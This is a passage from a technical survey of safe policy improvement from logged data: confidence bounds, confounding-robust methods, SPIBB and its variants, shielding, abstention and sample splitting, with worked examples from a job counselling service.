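| Their own bound | The sample variance after capping large terms | 0.154 |

They reason that lowering the largest terms to a cap cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest. Their theorem requires nonnegative terms, so it bounds the value of a policy but does not apply as it stands to a directly estimated gain, whose terms can be negative.

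Even the best of these bounds needs a lot of data. In a simulation built from a large company's website, the new advertising policy averaged 0.086 clicks per visitor, 12% more than the old policy's 0.0765. The lower bound on the new policy's value rose above the old policy's value only after about 2 million visitor histories.

Other methods get a smaller margin by relying on approximations. The t-test treats the average as normally distributed, which is reasonable in large samples. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues tested both, along with their capped bound, on a gamma distribution with the kind of long upper tail that importance weighting produces. They ran 100,000 trials with samples of 20 to 2,000 and counted how often a 95% lower bound exceeded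 the true mean. The capped bound never exceeded it, while the t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. A version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness had an error rate near 5% at all sample sizes.

The t-test was conservative in that experiment because the long tail pointed upwards. A sample that misses the rare large values has a low average, and one that contains them has a high average but also a large standard error, so the bound is seldom too high. In a directly estimated gain, the long tail can point downwards. If the logging policy seldom took the baseline's action, the few people who received it have large negative weights. Many samples will miss the most negative terms, and a service using the t-test will then adopt harmful candidates more often than δ allows. A service should therefore check the sign of its largest weights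 before relying on a normal approximation.

Cho and colleagues also use the normal lower bound, but for the cross-fitted doubly robust difference. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual terms divided by √n. They show that no other estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance in large samples, so this is the least conservative bound of its type. The bound holds for one candidate chosen without the test data. Evaluating several candidates requires a wider bound that holds for all of them at once.

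Their first simulated population shows what conservatism costs. Scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the average effect of treatment at each score equals the score itself. The best policy treats everyone with a score above zero, and its gain over treating no one is 0.5. For comparison they used a Hoeffding bound with the margin

66 × √(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

The constant 66 reflects the possible spread of the weighted outcomes. With δ = 0.05, the margin exceeds 0.5 until there are about 104,000 test observations. With fewer, even the best policy in the population fails the test unless its estimate is high by chance. Given the variances in their design, a normal bound with weighting alone reaches a margin of 0.5 at about 7,600 observations, and the doubly robust bound reaches it at about 2,700.

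The Hoeffding margin here equals about six standard errors of the weighted estimate. A candidate with no gain would pass roughly once in two billion attempts, so a service that asked for a 5% limit would in practice apply a far stricter one than the earlier weights on harm could justify. The same problem arises in the French data, where Cho and colleagues used a constant of 5.6. With 20,000 test observations, this gives a margin of 9.7 percentage points, compared with an estimated gain of 1.2 points from moving everyone to public counselling.

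### Hidden causes, missing actions and changed populations

These margins account only for sampling error. They are valid only if the recorded characteristics explain who received which action, every relevant action occurs in the data, and the future population resembles the past one. If any of these assumptions fails, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Estimates from ordinary records most often go wrong because of confounding, where something unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of job seekers are highly motivated and 40% of them find work, compared with 10% of the others, whichever programme they join. Counsellors sense motivation but do not record it, and they send 80% of motivated clients and 20% of the rest to the public programme. The re-employment rate is then 34% in the public programme and 16% in the private one. An analyst would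 estimate a gain of 18 points from moving clients from the private programme to the public one, when the move would have no effect. Random assignment prevents this error, unless participants drop out or switch programmes.

If the logging policy never took an action, the data contain no outcomes for it, and importance weighting in effect gives it an outcome of zero. Thomas and colleagues point out that if outcomes cannot be negative, this understates the candidate's value, so a lower bound on that value remains valid. However, it can overstate the gain, because the baseline's value is also understated if the baseline takes an action missing from the records. A doubly robust estimator uses predicted outcomes for the missing action, but there are no records of that action to correct the predictions.

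Rare actions cause a milder form of the same problem. If 6% of people receive one programme and 94% the other, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2.1 times as large as with an even split.

A change in the population can turn a gain into a loss. In the earlier invented example, older people gained 3 points and younger people lost 1, so moving everybody to public counselling gave a net gain because half the job seekers were older. If a recession brought in enough young people to reduce the older share to 20%, the same move would lose 0.2 points on average. The service can reweight its records to allow for a change in age, but not for a change in how well the programme works. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when conditions drift, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for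 this reason.

### Allowing for hidden causes

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, deal with confounding by asking how bad the candidate could be if hidden causes had up to a stated influence. Let p be the probability of an action given the recorded characteristics, and p* the true probability once the hidden causes are included. The user chooses a number Γ ≥ 1 and assumes that the odds p/(1 − p) and p*/(1 − p*) differ by at most a factor of Γ. A person with the ordinary weight w = 1/p then has a true weight between

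1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding and the range is a single point. In the example with unrecorded motivation, half of all clients entered each programme, so p = 0.5 and w = 2. The true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, so the true odds differed from the odds at p = 0.5 by a factor of four. With Γ = 4 the weights run from 1.25 to 5, and these endpoints are the true weights of the two kinds of client.

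For each candidate policy, the method finds the weights within these ranges that give the smallest estimated gain over the baseline, then chooses the policy for which this worst-case gain is largest. For the move to public counselling, the worst case gives successes in the public programme the lowest weight and failures the highest, and does the reverse in the private one. With Γ = 4, the estimated gain of 18 points becomes a possible loss of 32, so the service would keep the baseline. The worst-case gain stays positive only up to a Γ of about 1.6.

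The baseline's gain over itself is zero whatever the weights, so the chosen policy never has a negative worst-case estimate if the baseline is among the options. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true loss is at most the worst-case estimate plus a sampling term that shrinks with 1/√n.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, an American study of hormone replacement therapy. The study's observational part suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the investigators stopped the therapy arm of the parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had risen. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 records from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented bonus for treatment, which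 represented the therapy's other benefits.

For medium-sized bonuses, methods that ignored confounding did worse than treating no one, while the robust policy did better than that at moderate values of Γ. When the bonus was so large that almost everyone should have been treated, the robust policy treated too few people and did worse than an ordinary one. Because the bonus was invented, the results are weak evidence about hormone therapy itself, but they do show that protecting against hidden confounding also means missing some gains.

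These worst-case bounds are wider than they need to be. In the counselling example, the true weights must average 2 in each programme, but the worst-case weights in the public programme average 3.7. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that respect this constraint and estimates them with a correction similar to the doubly robust one. With Γ = 4, the possible loss falls from 32 points to 19, and the worst-case gain stays positive up to a Γ of about 2.1.

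In simulations with Γ = 6, the new method improved on random treatment by 0.89, compared with 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.18 for an ordinary doubly robust method. With Γ = 2, the ordinary method did best. In both cases, Γ was set to its true value, which a real user would not know.

Hess and colleagues also describe a policy as guaranteed to do no harm when its estimated worst case is better than the baseline, but their theorem adds a sampling term that can be very large. For a yes-or-no outcome with Γ = 4, δ = 5% and 10,000 records, that term is at least 1.4, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1. A usable safety test would need a tighter lower confidence bound on the worst-case gain.

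An analyst cannot estimate Γ from the data, because the hidden causes were not recorded. Kallus and Zhou suggest a comparison with recorded causes. The analyst leaves out age, for instance, sees how much the odds of treatment change, and considers whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes another check, for a job-training study with randomly assigned eligibility. The random assignment gives separate bounds on the effect of training, and the analyst can see how large Γ must be before the robust bounds become more cautious than those. A service without such a benchmark can report the largest Γ at which the candidate still passes and let its counsellors judge whether motivation could have influenced placements that strongly.

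## Building candidates that stay close to the baseline

A good candidate can fail a safety test if it changes decisions that the records contain little information about. A service can often do better with a candidate that departs from the baseline only where the data support the change. The potential gain is smaller, but the service has a better chance of demonstrating it.

Suppose older and younger job seekers each make up half the population. The public programme raises re-employment by 2 points among the older half, and the estimate of that effect has a standard error of 1 point. It raises re-employment by 1 point among the younger half, but few of them entered the programme in the past, so the standard error is 4 points.

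| Candidate | True gain | Standard error | Chance of passing a 5% test | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everyone | 1.5 | 2.06 | 18% | 0.27 |
| Move only the older half | 1.0 | 0.50 | 64% | 0.64 |

The narrower candidate gives up a third of the possible gain, yet its expected improvement is more than twice as high.

Errors about rare actions do more damage when decisions come in sequence. If a model overrates one rare action, it also overrates every earlier state that can lead to that action, so an optimiser will steer clients towards it from several steps away. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to pull the new policy towards actions that the data support.

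### The worst-case gain over plausible models

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start by fitting a Markov decision process to the records. For each state s and action a, they estimate the probability of every next state. They then limit how wrong those probabilities can be. With N(s,a) observations of the action in that state, the sum of the absolute errors is at most

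e(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) × ln(|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every state and action at once. A model is plausible if it respects all these limits.

The limits are loose when data are scarce. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 5%, the limit is still above 2 after 12 observations of an action, so the data rule out nothing about that action. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 5,000 observations.

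Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain:

maximise over π the minimum, over plausible models M, of V_M(π) − V_M(π₀).

The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the highest worst-case gain is never negative. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. The probability of adopting a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ, however many policies the search considers, because every policy is evaluated against the same set of models.

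The formula compares the two policies within the same model. A more common test accepts the candidate only if its lowest plausible value exceeds the baseline's highest, and Petrik and colleagues show how this can reject a real improvement. In their example, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state that is estimated precisely from the data. Both policies then take the same action in an uncertain state, where the reward is either +10 or −10, depending on the model. The new policy's value is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The common test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, even though it earns exactly 1 more than the baseline in either model.

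The best solution may have to choose actions at random. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two plausible models and these values:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action improves on the baseline in only one of the models, so neither guarantees a gain by itself. Mixing them guarantees a gain of 0.5 whichever model is true.

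The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard. In an ordinary worst-case problem, a computer can pick the most damaging transitions state by state. Here the same transitions also affect the baseline, so a choice that hurts the candidate in one state may hurt the baseline more elsewhere.

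The difficulty disappears if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same value in every plausible model, so only the candidate's worst case has to be found. Petrik and colleagues assume this in their approximate algorithm. They argue that the baseline usually generated the data and that errors in its transitions often affect both policies alike.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated website, where actions move customers between states of satisfaction and engagement, and on a battery used to buy and sell electricity. With few samples, it improved on the website's baseline far more than the other methods did, while a policy optimised as if the fitted model were true could be much worse than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most of the battery tests, although those results were averaged over only five runs.

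The approximation has a serious weakness when the baseline randomises. If the baseline might take any action, the algorithm treats the effects of all actions as known and so relies entirely on the fitted model. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) raised this objection and proposed a simpler method that applies to such baselines.

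### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Their method, SPIBB, takes its name from the title. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap. The user chooses a threshold N∧, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit a model to the data and count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Wherever a state–action pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
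3. In each state, put the remaining probability on the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.
4. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Consider a counselling service with two meetings. A client who does not find work after the first meeting returns for the second, and the value of a policy is the share of clients who find work after either one. The service has invented records for 100 clients and sets N∧ = 10:

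| Meeting and action | Baseline probability | Times tried | Found work | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: advice | 80% | 80 | 20 (25%) | 0% |
| First: training course | 20% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 100% |
| Second: advice | 95% | 70 | 21 (30%) | 95% |
| Second: work trial | 5% | 4 | 2 (50%) | 5% |

The work trial has only four observations, so its probability stays at 5%. Advice is the only other option at the second meeting, so it stays at 95%. A client who reaches that meeting has an estimated 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 31% chance of finding work there.

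Both actions at the first meeting have enough data. If we include the chance of success at the second meeting, advice leads to work for 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.31 = 48.3% of clients, and the course does so for 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.31 = 51.7%. The SPIBB policy therefore sends everyone on the course. The baseline's estimated value is 48.9%, so the estimated gain is 2.8 points.

Without a threshold, the algorithm would also give a work trial to everyone who returned. This policy's estimated value is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%, an apparent gain of 16 points. But suppose work trials succeed only 10% of the time and the other estimates are correct. Four trials would still produce at least two successes in about 5% of samples. The policy chosen without a threshold would have a true value of 37%, which is 10.5 points below the baseline, while the SPIBB policy would still gain 2.8 points. If the 50% estimate were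 right, SPIBB would miss a further gain of 13.3 points.

### SPIBB in simulation

Laroche and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments, where they could calculate the true value of every policy. Their main example was a grid of 25 squares on which an agent tries to reach the opposite corner, and each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. For each data set size, they generated 100,000 data sets and recorded the average value of the resulting policies and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

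Ordinary optimisation on the fitted model improved on the baseline on average but quite often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they occurred only once or twice in a large data set, and the optimiser favoured those whose few results happened to be good. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight losses with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. With N∧ = 20 it was safe and still came close to the best policy on large data sets. The high-confidence method of Thomas and colleagues, described earlier, was nearly safe, but its policies were further from the optimum.

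How much SPIBB helps depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated decision processes with a poor baseline, ordinary optimisation was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious until the data sets grew. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. An organisation that has tuned its policy for years is closer to the second situation.

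When states are continuous, no two are exactly alike, so the method also needs some way to count observations. In a helicopter simulation, Laroche and colleagues counted a recorded state as a fraction of an observation if it was close to the current one. A neural network trained without the threshold performed worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB improved on the baseline on average and in the worst 10% of 300 runs.

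The theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead in the grid problem, SPIBB still outperformed its competitors but was not completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and data sets of up to 20 trajectories. The algorithm also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a service would not have on record if its counsellors use their own judgement. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove a similar guarantee when the algorithm estimates those probabilities from the data, and they find that performance falls only a little.

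### The guarantee and the thresholds people use

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V(π₀) − ζ.

The margin is

ζ = (4v / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − Ĝ,

where v is the largest possible absolute value of a return, γ is the discount factor and Ĝ is the estimated gain in the fitted model. A higher threshold shrinks the part that comes from sampling error, but it also leaves fewer decisions to improve, which tends to reduce Ĝ. If ζ is negative, the policy is better than the baseline by at least that amount with the stated probability.

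For the grid problem, γ is 0.95 and v is 1. With δ = 5% and N∧ = 20, the first part of ζ is about 128, although no policy's value can fall by more than 1. Reducing this part to 0.1 would require a threshold N∧ of about 33 million observations for each state–action pair. At that threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline on any data set of realistic size.

The formula requires so many observations because it covers every state–action pair and every permitted policy at once, and allows for errors accumulating in the most damaging way. A later bound, quoted in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025), replaces the term 2^|S| with powers of the numbers of states and actions. In the grid problem, this lowers the logarithm from 25.6 to 14.3 and the threshold by 44%, but the threshold is still millions of observations.

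SPIBB's margin has an advantage in long sequences, where importance weighting can need exponentially more data. For a fixed v, the margin grows only in proportion to the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

In practice, researchers choose N∧ by experiment. Laroche and colleagues found that thresholds between 5 and 20 can work well, but they could compare their results with true values over thousands of data sets. A service has only one data set and no true values. It can reasonably use a low threshold to build a candidate, but it has to limit harm through a safety test on data not used to build that candidate.

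### Variants that relax the rule

Copying the baseline exactly has a drawback: SPIBB also copies rare actions that look bad. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. An earlier draft of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* included a stricter variant that bars rare actions altogether. In the example below, actions 1 and 4 have too few observations:

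| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | May lower rare actions | Bars rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rare) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 (rare) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Barring rare actions often proved unsafe. Doing so departs from the baseline, and the resulting loss in performance cannot be estimated from the data. A good baseline may take an action rarely because it is right only in unusual situations. The variant that may lower the probability of rare actions has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original rule in most experiments and was also safer. When the baseline collected the data, rare actions were usually worse than average, so dropping them tended to help. With randomly collected data, this advantage disappeared and the original rule was slightly better.

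All these rules treat 9 observations and 11 observations very differently if the threshold is 10. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget ε in each state:

Σₐ e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Moving probability to or from a poorly observed action uses more of the budget than moving it to or from a well-observed one. A linear program finds the best policy within this budget. A faster approximate algorithm repeatedly moves probability from the worst action to the action with the largest improvement per unit of error.

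In the counselling example, suppose the error is √((2/N) × ln(2|S||A|/δ)), one of the two forms that Nadjahi and colleagues use. With δ = 5%, it is 0.38 for advice at the second meeting and 1.59 for the work trial. A budget of 0.2 lets the service move 0.2 / (0.38 + 1.59) = 10% of clients from advice to work trials, which raises the share in trials from 5% to 15%. At the first meeting, the share sent on the course rises from 20% to 39%. The soft rule's policy gains 2.1 points if work trials really succeed half the time but loses 0.8 if they succeed 10% of the time, a small risk that the threshold rule avoids.

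Nadjahi and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same very wide margin, εv/(1 − γ), as Satija and colleagues' guarantee described earlier. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the new policy stays within the budget and, in every state, its actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's. These comparisons must use the baseline's estimated values, so the result covers only one round of improvement. Their guarantee for repeated rounds needs a further assumption about how errors spread between states, and it worsens with the cube of the planning horizon.

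The soft variant nevertheless did better than SPIBB in experiments. On random decision processes with a strong baseline, the approximate version had higher average performance than SPIBB and smaller losses in the worst 1% of runs. The theory is stronger when the method is limited to one round, but this limit made it no safer in practice and reduced its performance on large data sets. In the helicopter problem, at the best settings, even the worst 10% of runs averaged more than the baseline's mean.

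The multi-objective method of Satija and colleagues extends this approach to several outcomes. The new policy must look at least as good as the baseline on each outcome in every state. If the training course appeared to raise re-employment but lower wages, the service would not send more people on it.

The same principle applies to systems that learn while in use. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) keep each update close to the current policy and prove that, under their conditions, performance improves at every step. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods.

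### Making the same data go further

Knowledge about the environment can reduce how many decisions must stay with the baseline. Engelen and colleagues use cases where the same unknown probability governs several state–action pairs. The user needs to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If a data set contains five moves from each of 100 squares, ordinary SPIBB estimates each square's chance from five observations, while pooling uses all 500. With a threshold of 200 observations, pooling allows improvement on every square, but ordinary SPIBB allows it on none.

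The algorithm also removes some actions before looking at the data. For each state, it calculates the highest value a policy could guarantee, even if every chance event went as badly as possible. It then discards any action that would yield less than this even if every chance event went as well as possible. Without this step, SPIBB would have to keep giving such an action its baseline probability whenever the data contained too few examples of it.

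Across five simulated problems, pooling worked in the four with shared probabilities, and in two of them it reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. Removing actions reduced the data needed in two problems, by up to a similar factor. A more precise way of finding useless actions was impractical, since one solver took six hours to check a single state–action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

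Pooling also spreads mistakes, because if the estimate of a shared probability is bad by chance, every decision that depends on it goes wrong. In three of the problems, some runs ended below the baseline, and the losses were worse with pooling than without it. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, but the theoretical limit on the loss fell only from about 41 to 19, roughly consistent with the square root in the margin.

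Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. They use the data to compute an interval for each transition probability, then calculate the worst-case chance that an action will lead to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target. A "shield" removes every action for which this chance is too high, even if the baseline uses it. SPIBB then optimises over the remaining actions.

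They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four problems, with N∧ between 3 and 7. Shielding improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce, but the difference mostly disappeared with large data sets. In a maze based on Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average than the full set of unshielded runs at every data size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

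Much of the benefit at small sample sizes must come from the added knowledge. Galesloot and colleagues used a 10% error rate. At that rate, in a problem with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states per action, the interval for a transition covers every probability from 0 to 1 until the data contain the action at least five times. Until then, the shield can distinguish between actions only by where they might lead.

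The shield changes the baseline by removing its unsafe actions and sharing their probability among the others, so SPIBB's guarantee applies to this altered baseline rather than the original. If the removed actions were risky but led to high rewards, the final policy could have a lower value than the original baseline. A service that has promised not to reduce average performance would still have to compare the new policy with the one it currently uses.

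### Abstaining where good policies disagree

When each person needs only one decision, as with the age cutoffs, there are no sequences of states to count. *Policy Learning with Abstention* instead uses disagreement between good policies to find the people about whom the data are inconclusive. For two treatments, the algorithm has four steps:

1. On half the data, find the policy with the highest estimated value, π̂.
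2. Keep every other policy in the class whose estimated value is close enough to that of π̂.
3. Turn each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with π̂.
4. On the other half of the data, choose the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, counting a small bonus p for each abstention.

What counts as close enough in step 2 depends on how much two policies differ. The permitted shortfall is proportional to

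α² + α√D,

where D is the average difference between the two policies' weighted outcomes in the sample and α² is roughly the complexity of the policy class divided by the number of observations. A policy that treats almost the same people as π̂ has to come very close to its estimated value, because their common cases cancel and the data measure the difference precisely. A policy that treats many people differently can fall further behind and still remain in the set.

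Suppose the cutoff with the highest estimated gain is 36, and cutoffs from 30 to 45 are close enough. The cutoffs of 36 and 45 assign different programmes only to people aged 36 to 44. The abstaining version of the 45 cutoff therefore moves everyone aged 45 or over to the public programme, leaves everyone under 36 in the private one, and makes no decision about those in between.

In step 4, abstaining earns the average outcome of the two programmes plus a bonus, p. If the public programme raises re-employment among people aged 36 to 44 by 1 point, that average is half a point below the better programme, so abstaining scores higher whenever p exceeds 0.5 points. The size of p therefore determines how small an effect must be for the algorithm to abstain.

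The service turns the result into a usable policy by applying the baseline wherever the algorithm abstained. If the baseline is private counselling for everyone, people aged 36 to 44 stay in private counselling, and the final rule is a cutoff of 45. If the algorithm had chosen the abstaining version of the cutoff of 30, the undecided group would have been aged 30 to 35, and applying the baseline to them would have raised the cutoff to 36. With this baseline, the procedure never moves more people than the cutoff with the highest estimate would. If counsellors currently decide case by case, they would keep doing so for the undecided group.

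Abstention also speeds up learning in theory. Without it, the regret of the best general methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. *Policy Learning with Abstention* proves that, with known assignment probabilities and a fixed bonus for abstaining, regret against the best policy in the class shrinks at a rate of 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the same increase in data cuts the bound to little more than a hundredth. Ordinary methods have most difficulty with people for whom the two treatments are almost equally good, and the bonus makes it unnecessary to decide about them. A doubly robust version achieves the same rate with estimated assignment probabilities if the product of the errors in the assignment and outcome models is small enough.

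However, the bonus is only part of the scoring, and the service never receives it. The fast rate carries over to the final policy if the baseline outperforms a random choice between the treatments by at least p in the undecided group. This is plausible when experienced counsellors make those decisions, but a poor baseline may not meet the condition. The bound also compares the policy with the best one in the class, so it does not by itself limit the chance of doing worse than the baseline. A service can check for that risk with a safety test on fresh data.

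### Capping the ratio to the baseline

Abstention leaves some people entirely to the baseline. *Conformal Policy Control* instead limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the baseline to take any action:

π(a|x) ≤ c × π₀(a|x).

With a cap of c = 1, the new policy must equal the baseline, and a higher cap lets it move further towards the candidate. The cap also prevents the new policy from taking any action that the baseline never takes.

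The cap bounds any harm that depends on the person and the action. The new policy takes each action at most c times as often as the baseline, so it causes at most c times as much harm. If 6% of clients drop out of counselling under the baseline, at most 18% would drop out under a policy with a cap of 3. This bound needs no model of the outcomes, but it assumes that all the extra probability goes to the most harmful cases.

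Records from the baseline allow a less pessimistic choice of c. Suppose the baseline randomly sends 20% of clients to the public programme and 80% to the private one. The candidate would send everyone to the public programme. Among 1,000 past clients, 20 of the 200 in the public programme and 40 of the 800 in the private one dropped out. The service will accept a dropout rate of 8%.

With a cap of 3, the service could send 60% of clients to the public programme. Each past client in the public programme would get an importance weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each in the private programme would get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated dropout rate is (20 × 3 + 40 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 8%, which equals the limit and is far below the 18% from the simple bound.

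That estimate doesn't allow for sampling error. Conformal methods provide guarantees for finite samples by treating the next case as another draw of the same kind as the past ones. In a simple version of the correction, the service adds an imagined client who drops out and has the highest possible weight. The estimate becomes (80 + 3) / (1,000 + 3) = 8.3%, so a cap of 3 is too high. The largest cap that meets the limit is about 2.75, which sends 55% of clients to the public programme. With only 100 past clients and the same dropout rates, the cap would fall to about 1.6 and the share to 31%.

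The cap also keeps the estimates stable, because no single decision's importance weight can exceed c. But the product of the weights can still become very large over a long sequence of decisions.

Unlike the limit on harmful adoptions, a limit on dropouts controls how often a particular bad outcome occurs. A policy could meet this limit and still lower re-employment, so the service would still need to test whether sending 55% of clients to the public programme improves on the baseline.

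## Choosing which candidate to put to the test

Each method above can produce many candidates, one for every threshold, budget or cap. A service that tests them all on the same data and adopts any that passes has many chances to adopt one that is worse than the baseline. If 20 candidates were all just below the baseline and their estimates were independent, at least one would pass a test at the 5% level about 64% of the time.

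### Keeping the search apart from the test

The usual solution is sample splitting, which *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (Yin and Small, 2026) traces to a 1975 article by the statistician David Cox. The service randomly divides its records into a selection set and a test set. It uses the selection set to pick one candidate, by any method, and tests that candidate once on the test set. If the candidate fails, the service keeps the baseline.

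The test records play no part in the choice, so for them the candidate is a fixed policy. If it is harmful, it passes with probability at most δ, whether the search covered 20 policies or 20 million. Averaged over all the selection sets the service might have drawn,

P(harmful adoption) ≤ δ × P(the chosen candidate is harmful) ≤ δ.

A bad selection method therefore cannot raise the error rate above δ, but it can waste the test on a candidate that is likely to fail or would improve little on the baseline.

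The protection covers only one test. If the service tries its second choice on the same test set after the first one fails, the chance of a harmful adoption can approach 2δ.

Splitting also doesn't help if the list of candidates is poor. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) divides the forgone gain into the gap between the best feasible policy and the best safe candidate on the list, and the gap between that candidate and the one the procedure picks. A better selection rule can reduce only the second gap.

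### How much data to spend on the choice

Cho and colleagues used 20% of the data to select a candidate and 80% to test it, keeping the split that Thomas and colleagues had used. Other splits are common. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* uses half for each. *Safety Test*, part of a University of Massachusetts programming tutorial, uses 40% for selection, but describes this as arbitrary and the best split as an open question.

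With 20% of the records used for selection and 80% for the test, the standard error in the test is 12% larger than it would be with all the data. The standard error in the selection set is twice as large as in the test, because the selection set has a quarter as many records. Moving records from one stage to the other makes estimates more precise in the stage that gains them and less precise in the stage that loses them.

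Suppose one candidate's true gain is three times the standard error of an estimate from the full data set, and all the other candidates have no gain. The estimates are independent and equally precise. The service picks the candidate with the highest estimate in the selection set and then tests it at the 5% level.

| Share used for selection | Good candidate passes if chosen | Service adopts it, 2 candidates | Service adopts it, 10 candidates |
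|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 66% | 29% |
| 20% | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| 30% | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 64% | 48% |
| 75% | 44% | 43% | 37% |

With two candidates, the usual 20% is close to the best share. With ten, the good candidate is harder to find, so the best share rises to about 45%. A 20/80 split then loses about a fifth of the attainable gain.

Yin and Small found the same pattern in a related problem, where researchers use part of their data to decide which of many health outcomes to test. As the share of data kept for the test grew, the chance of detecting real effects rose and then fell, changing little near its peak. In one simulation with 1,000 outcomes and 1,000 matched pairs of people, any test share from 46% to 83% came within 5% of the best result. The best share also depended on the kind of error researchers wanted to limit, so Yin and Small recommend keeping about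 60% for the test to limit the chance of any false finding, and about 90% to limit the proportion of findings that are false.

To find the best split for a particular study, researchers can take the real outcomes of untreated people, add invented effects of a plausible size, and try every split from 1% to 99%. A service could do the same with records from earlier years.

A small selection set can be enough even when there are many candidates. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, simulated a choice among 2,500 policies with 1,000 observations. Using 25% of the data for selection led to an adoption in 51% of runs and an average gain of 0.051. These figures fell to 40% and 0.040 with 50% of the data, and to 21% and 0.018 with 75%. The 2,500 policies came from only five scoring rules with 500 cutoffs each, so many were nearly identical, and a policy with a cutoff close to the best one would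 have done almost as well.

Chakraborty, Lee and Katsevich (2026), in *Power of masking methods for adaptive testing*, analysed a simplified model in which researchers learn from the data what kind of effect to look for and then test for it. Splitting the data between the two steps weakened both, and even the best split detected fewer real effects than an idealised method that used all the data for both steps and corrected exactly for the reuse.

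### Three selection rules

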